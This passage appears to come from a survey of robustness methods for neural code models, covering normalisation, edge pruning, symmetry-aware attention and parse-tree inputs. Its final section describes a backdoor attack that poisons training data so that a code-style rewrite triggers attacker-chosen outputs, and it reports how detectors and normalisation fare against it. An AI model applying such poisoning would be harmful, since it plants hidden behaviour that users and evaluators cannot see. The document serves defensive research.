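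When edits work in only one direction, normalisation can reduce accuracy more than necessary. For example, an attacker might be able to turn a rare program into either of two common ones, neither of which can be turned into anything else. The normaliser puts all three in one group, so they get the same answer, but a model that gave the two common programs different answers might be right more often, even under attack.

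Wang, Alhanahnah and colleagues tested their method on Quiring and colleagues' authorship attack, which had reduced accuracy to about 1%. Normalisation raised accuracy under attack by up to 70 percentage points compared with no defence, and by about 45 points compared with adversarial training. Training took less than 12 hours instead of more than 20 days. The normaliser was designed for the transformations in this attack, so the test doesn't show how it would handle others.

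An unsafe normalisation rule can hide an important difference from a classifier, but nobody runs the normalised program. A coding agent has to change the real code, so its edits to the normalised version need to be translated back, and a mistake in the rules could break the program.

### Limiting what can affect an answer

Another approach is to design the model so that irrelevant parts of a program can't influence its predictions. *Adversarial Robustness for Code* (Bielik and Vechev, 2020) did this for a model that predicts the types of variables and expressions. In one example, renaming a variable from `hex` to `color` made a model predict that a string was a number. A call to JavaScript's `parseInt` returns a number whatever its arguments are called, so predicting the type of that call doesn't need to depend on their names.

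Their model is a graph neural network, which passes information along the edges of a syntax tree and some extra links, such as those between uses of the same variable. They use gradients to estimate which nodes matter for each prediction, then keep as few edges as possible while still connecting those nodes to the place where the model makes its prediction. Whether an edge stays depends only on its type and the types of the nodes it connects, so renaming a variable can't change which edges remain.

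The model can also abstain if it is not confident enough. Further models then attempt the remaining predictions, using the types already found. Adversarial training alone improved robustness by 0% to 7%, depending on the network, while the complete method improved it by 15%. Abstaining makes robustness easier to achieve, because the model only has to be right or abstain on every version, so a model that always abstained would be perfectly robust but useless. Ramakrishnan and colleagues also point out that Bielik and Vechev's attack used a greedy search with few candidates, so a stronger search might have found more failures.

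*Exploiting Code Symmetries for Learning Program Semantics* (2023) builds robustness to certain reorderings into the attention mechanism itself. Consider these lines:

```python
x = 1
y = 2
return x + y
```

The first two lines don't depend on each other, and the third uses both in the same way. A program dependence graph links each statement to those it depends on, so swapping the first two lines leaves the pattern of links unchanged. The network's attention layers are equivariant to such swaps, meaning that when the statements change places, their internal vectors do too. A final step that ignores order then gives the same answer for both versions, without any training on reordered code.

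This guarantee covers only reorderings that the graph identifies as symmetries. To be safe, the graph includes dependencies that might not exist, which can rule out harmless swaps. The guarantee doesn't cover new names or inserted statements, and reordering was the least harmful kind of edit in Xu and colleagues' tests of clone detectors. The method also requires analysing each program separately. Compilers usually find dependencies in an intermediate form of the code, and matching these to a language model's input tokens takes considerable engineering.

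### Adding parse trees to a language model

Gao and colleagues give a language model the parse tree as an extra input. A parser first divides each sentence into phrases, and the system computes a vector for each phrase by averaging the vectors of its tokens and transforming the result. At every layer, the model's tokens can draw on these phrase vectors:

```
new token vector = old token vector + 0.15 · mask · (gated information from the phrases)
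```

Each part of the attention mechanism has a gate, a learned number between 0 and 1, that lets the model ignore the tree where it doesn't help. A mask is set to 0 for the answer options in a multiple-choice question, so the tree can't change them directly.

Gao and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 fill-in-the-blank questions, before and after edits such as changing active sentences to passive, adding a relative clause or moving a phrase. The results, in percent, separate the effect of the trees from that of fine-tuning:

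| Version of the model | Right on original | Right on rewritten | Same answer to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 76.21 | 72.34 | 91.90 |
| Fine-tuned without trees | 78.47 | 74.76 | 91.05 |
| Trees and fine-tuning from the start | 80.11 | 79.02 | 94.18 |
| Trees, with training in stages | 81.68 | 80.42 | 98.27 |

Fine-tuning improved accuracy but not consistency. Adding the tree input raised consistency by about three points, and training in stages added another four. Staged training first fine-tunes the model without trees, then trains only the tree components, and finally trains both together. The figures imply that the model trained this way answered both forms correctly for at least 80% of the questions, compared with at most 75% for the model fine-tuned without trees.

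The tree components also added about 1.5 billion trainable parameters, so extra capacity could explain part of the gain. Gao and colleagues examined this by varying the quality of the trees on ordinary fill-in-the-blank questions. Accuracy was 84.0% with a good parser, 80.7% with a weaker one and 70.5% with random trees, compared with 83.7% for fine-tuning without trees. The trees affected the model's answers, but good trees barely improved accuracy over fine-tuning without them, and weaker or random trees reduced it. Gao and colleagues did not run this control for the consistency test.

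On a separate test of judging whether sentences are grammatical, Qwen scored 59.7 before any further training, 53.3 after fine-tuning without trees and 56.6 with the full method. The tree input recovered only about half of the 6.4 points lost in fine-tuning.

### Training that creates sensitivity

Training on rewritten programs can also make a model less robust if someone has paired those programs with wrong answers. Ye, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models*, show that an attacker can use such poisoned examples to turn a semantics-preserving rewrite into a backdoor trigger. The examples pair code written in an unusual but valid style with an answer the attacker chose. The model learns to give that answer when the style appears and otherwise behaves normally.

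The attack often succeeded more than 90% of the time when 5% of the training data was poisoned, and performance on ordinary inputs fell by less than 1%. Normal accuracy tests would therefore miss it. A robustness test could reveal the backdoor only if its rules happened to produce the trigger.

Ye and colleagues tested several defences against triggers based on code style. On two of the models, four automated detectors found an average of only 18% to 21% of the poisoned examples, compared with 52% to 66% for triggers that use odd names or dead code. Normalisation worked only if it covered the construct used as the trigger. In one test, converting that construct to a different style throughout the code reduced the attack's success rate from 89% to 7%. Normalising a different construct had almost no effect, and accidentally choosing the trigger as the standard style raised the success rate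 to 99%. Asking language models to rewrite the code in a standard style removed about 63% of the style triggers on average, compared with about 97% of the triggers based on names or dead code.
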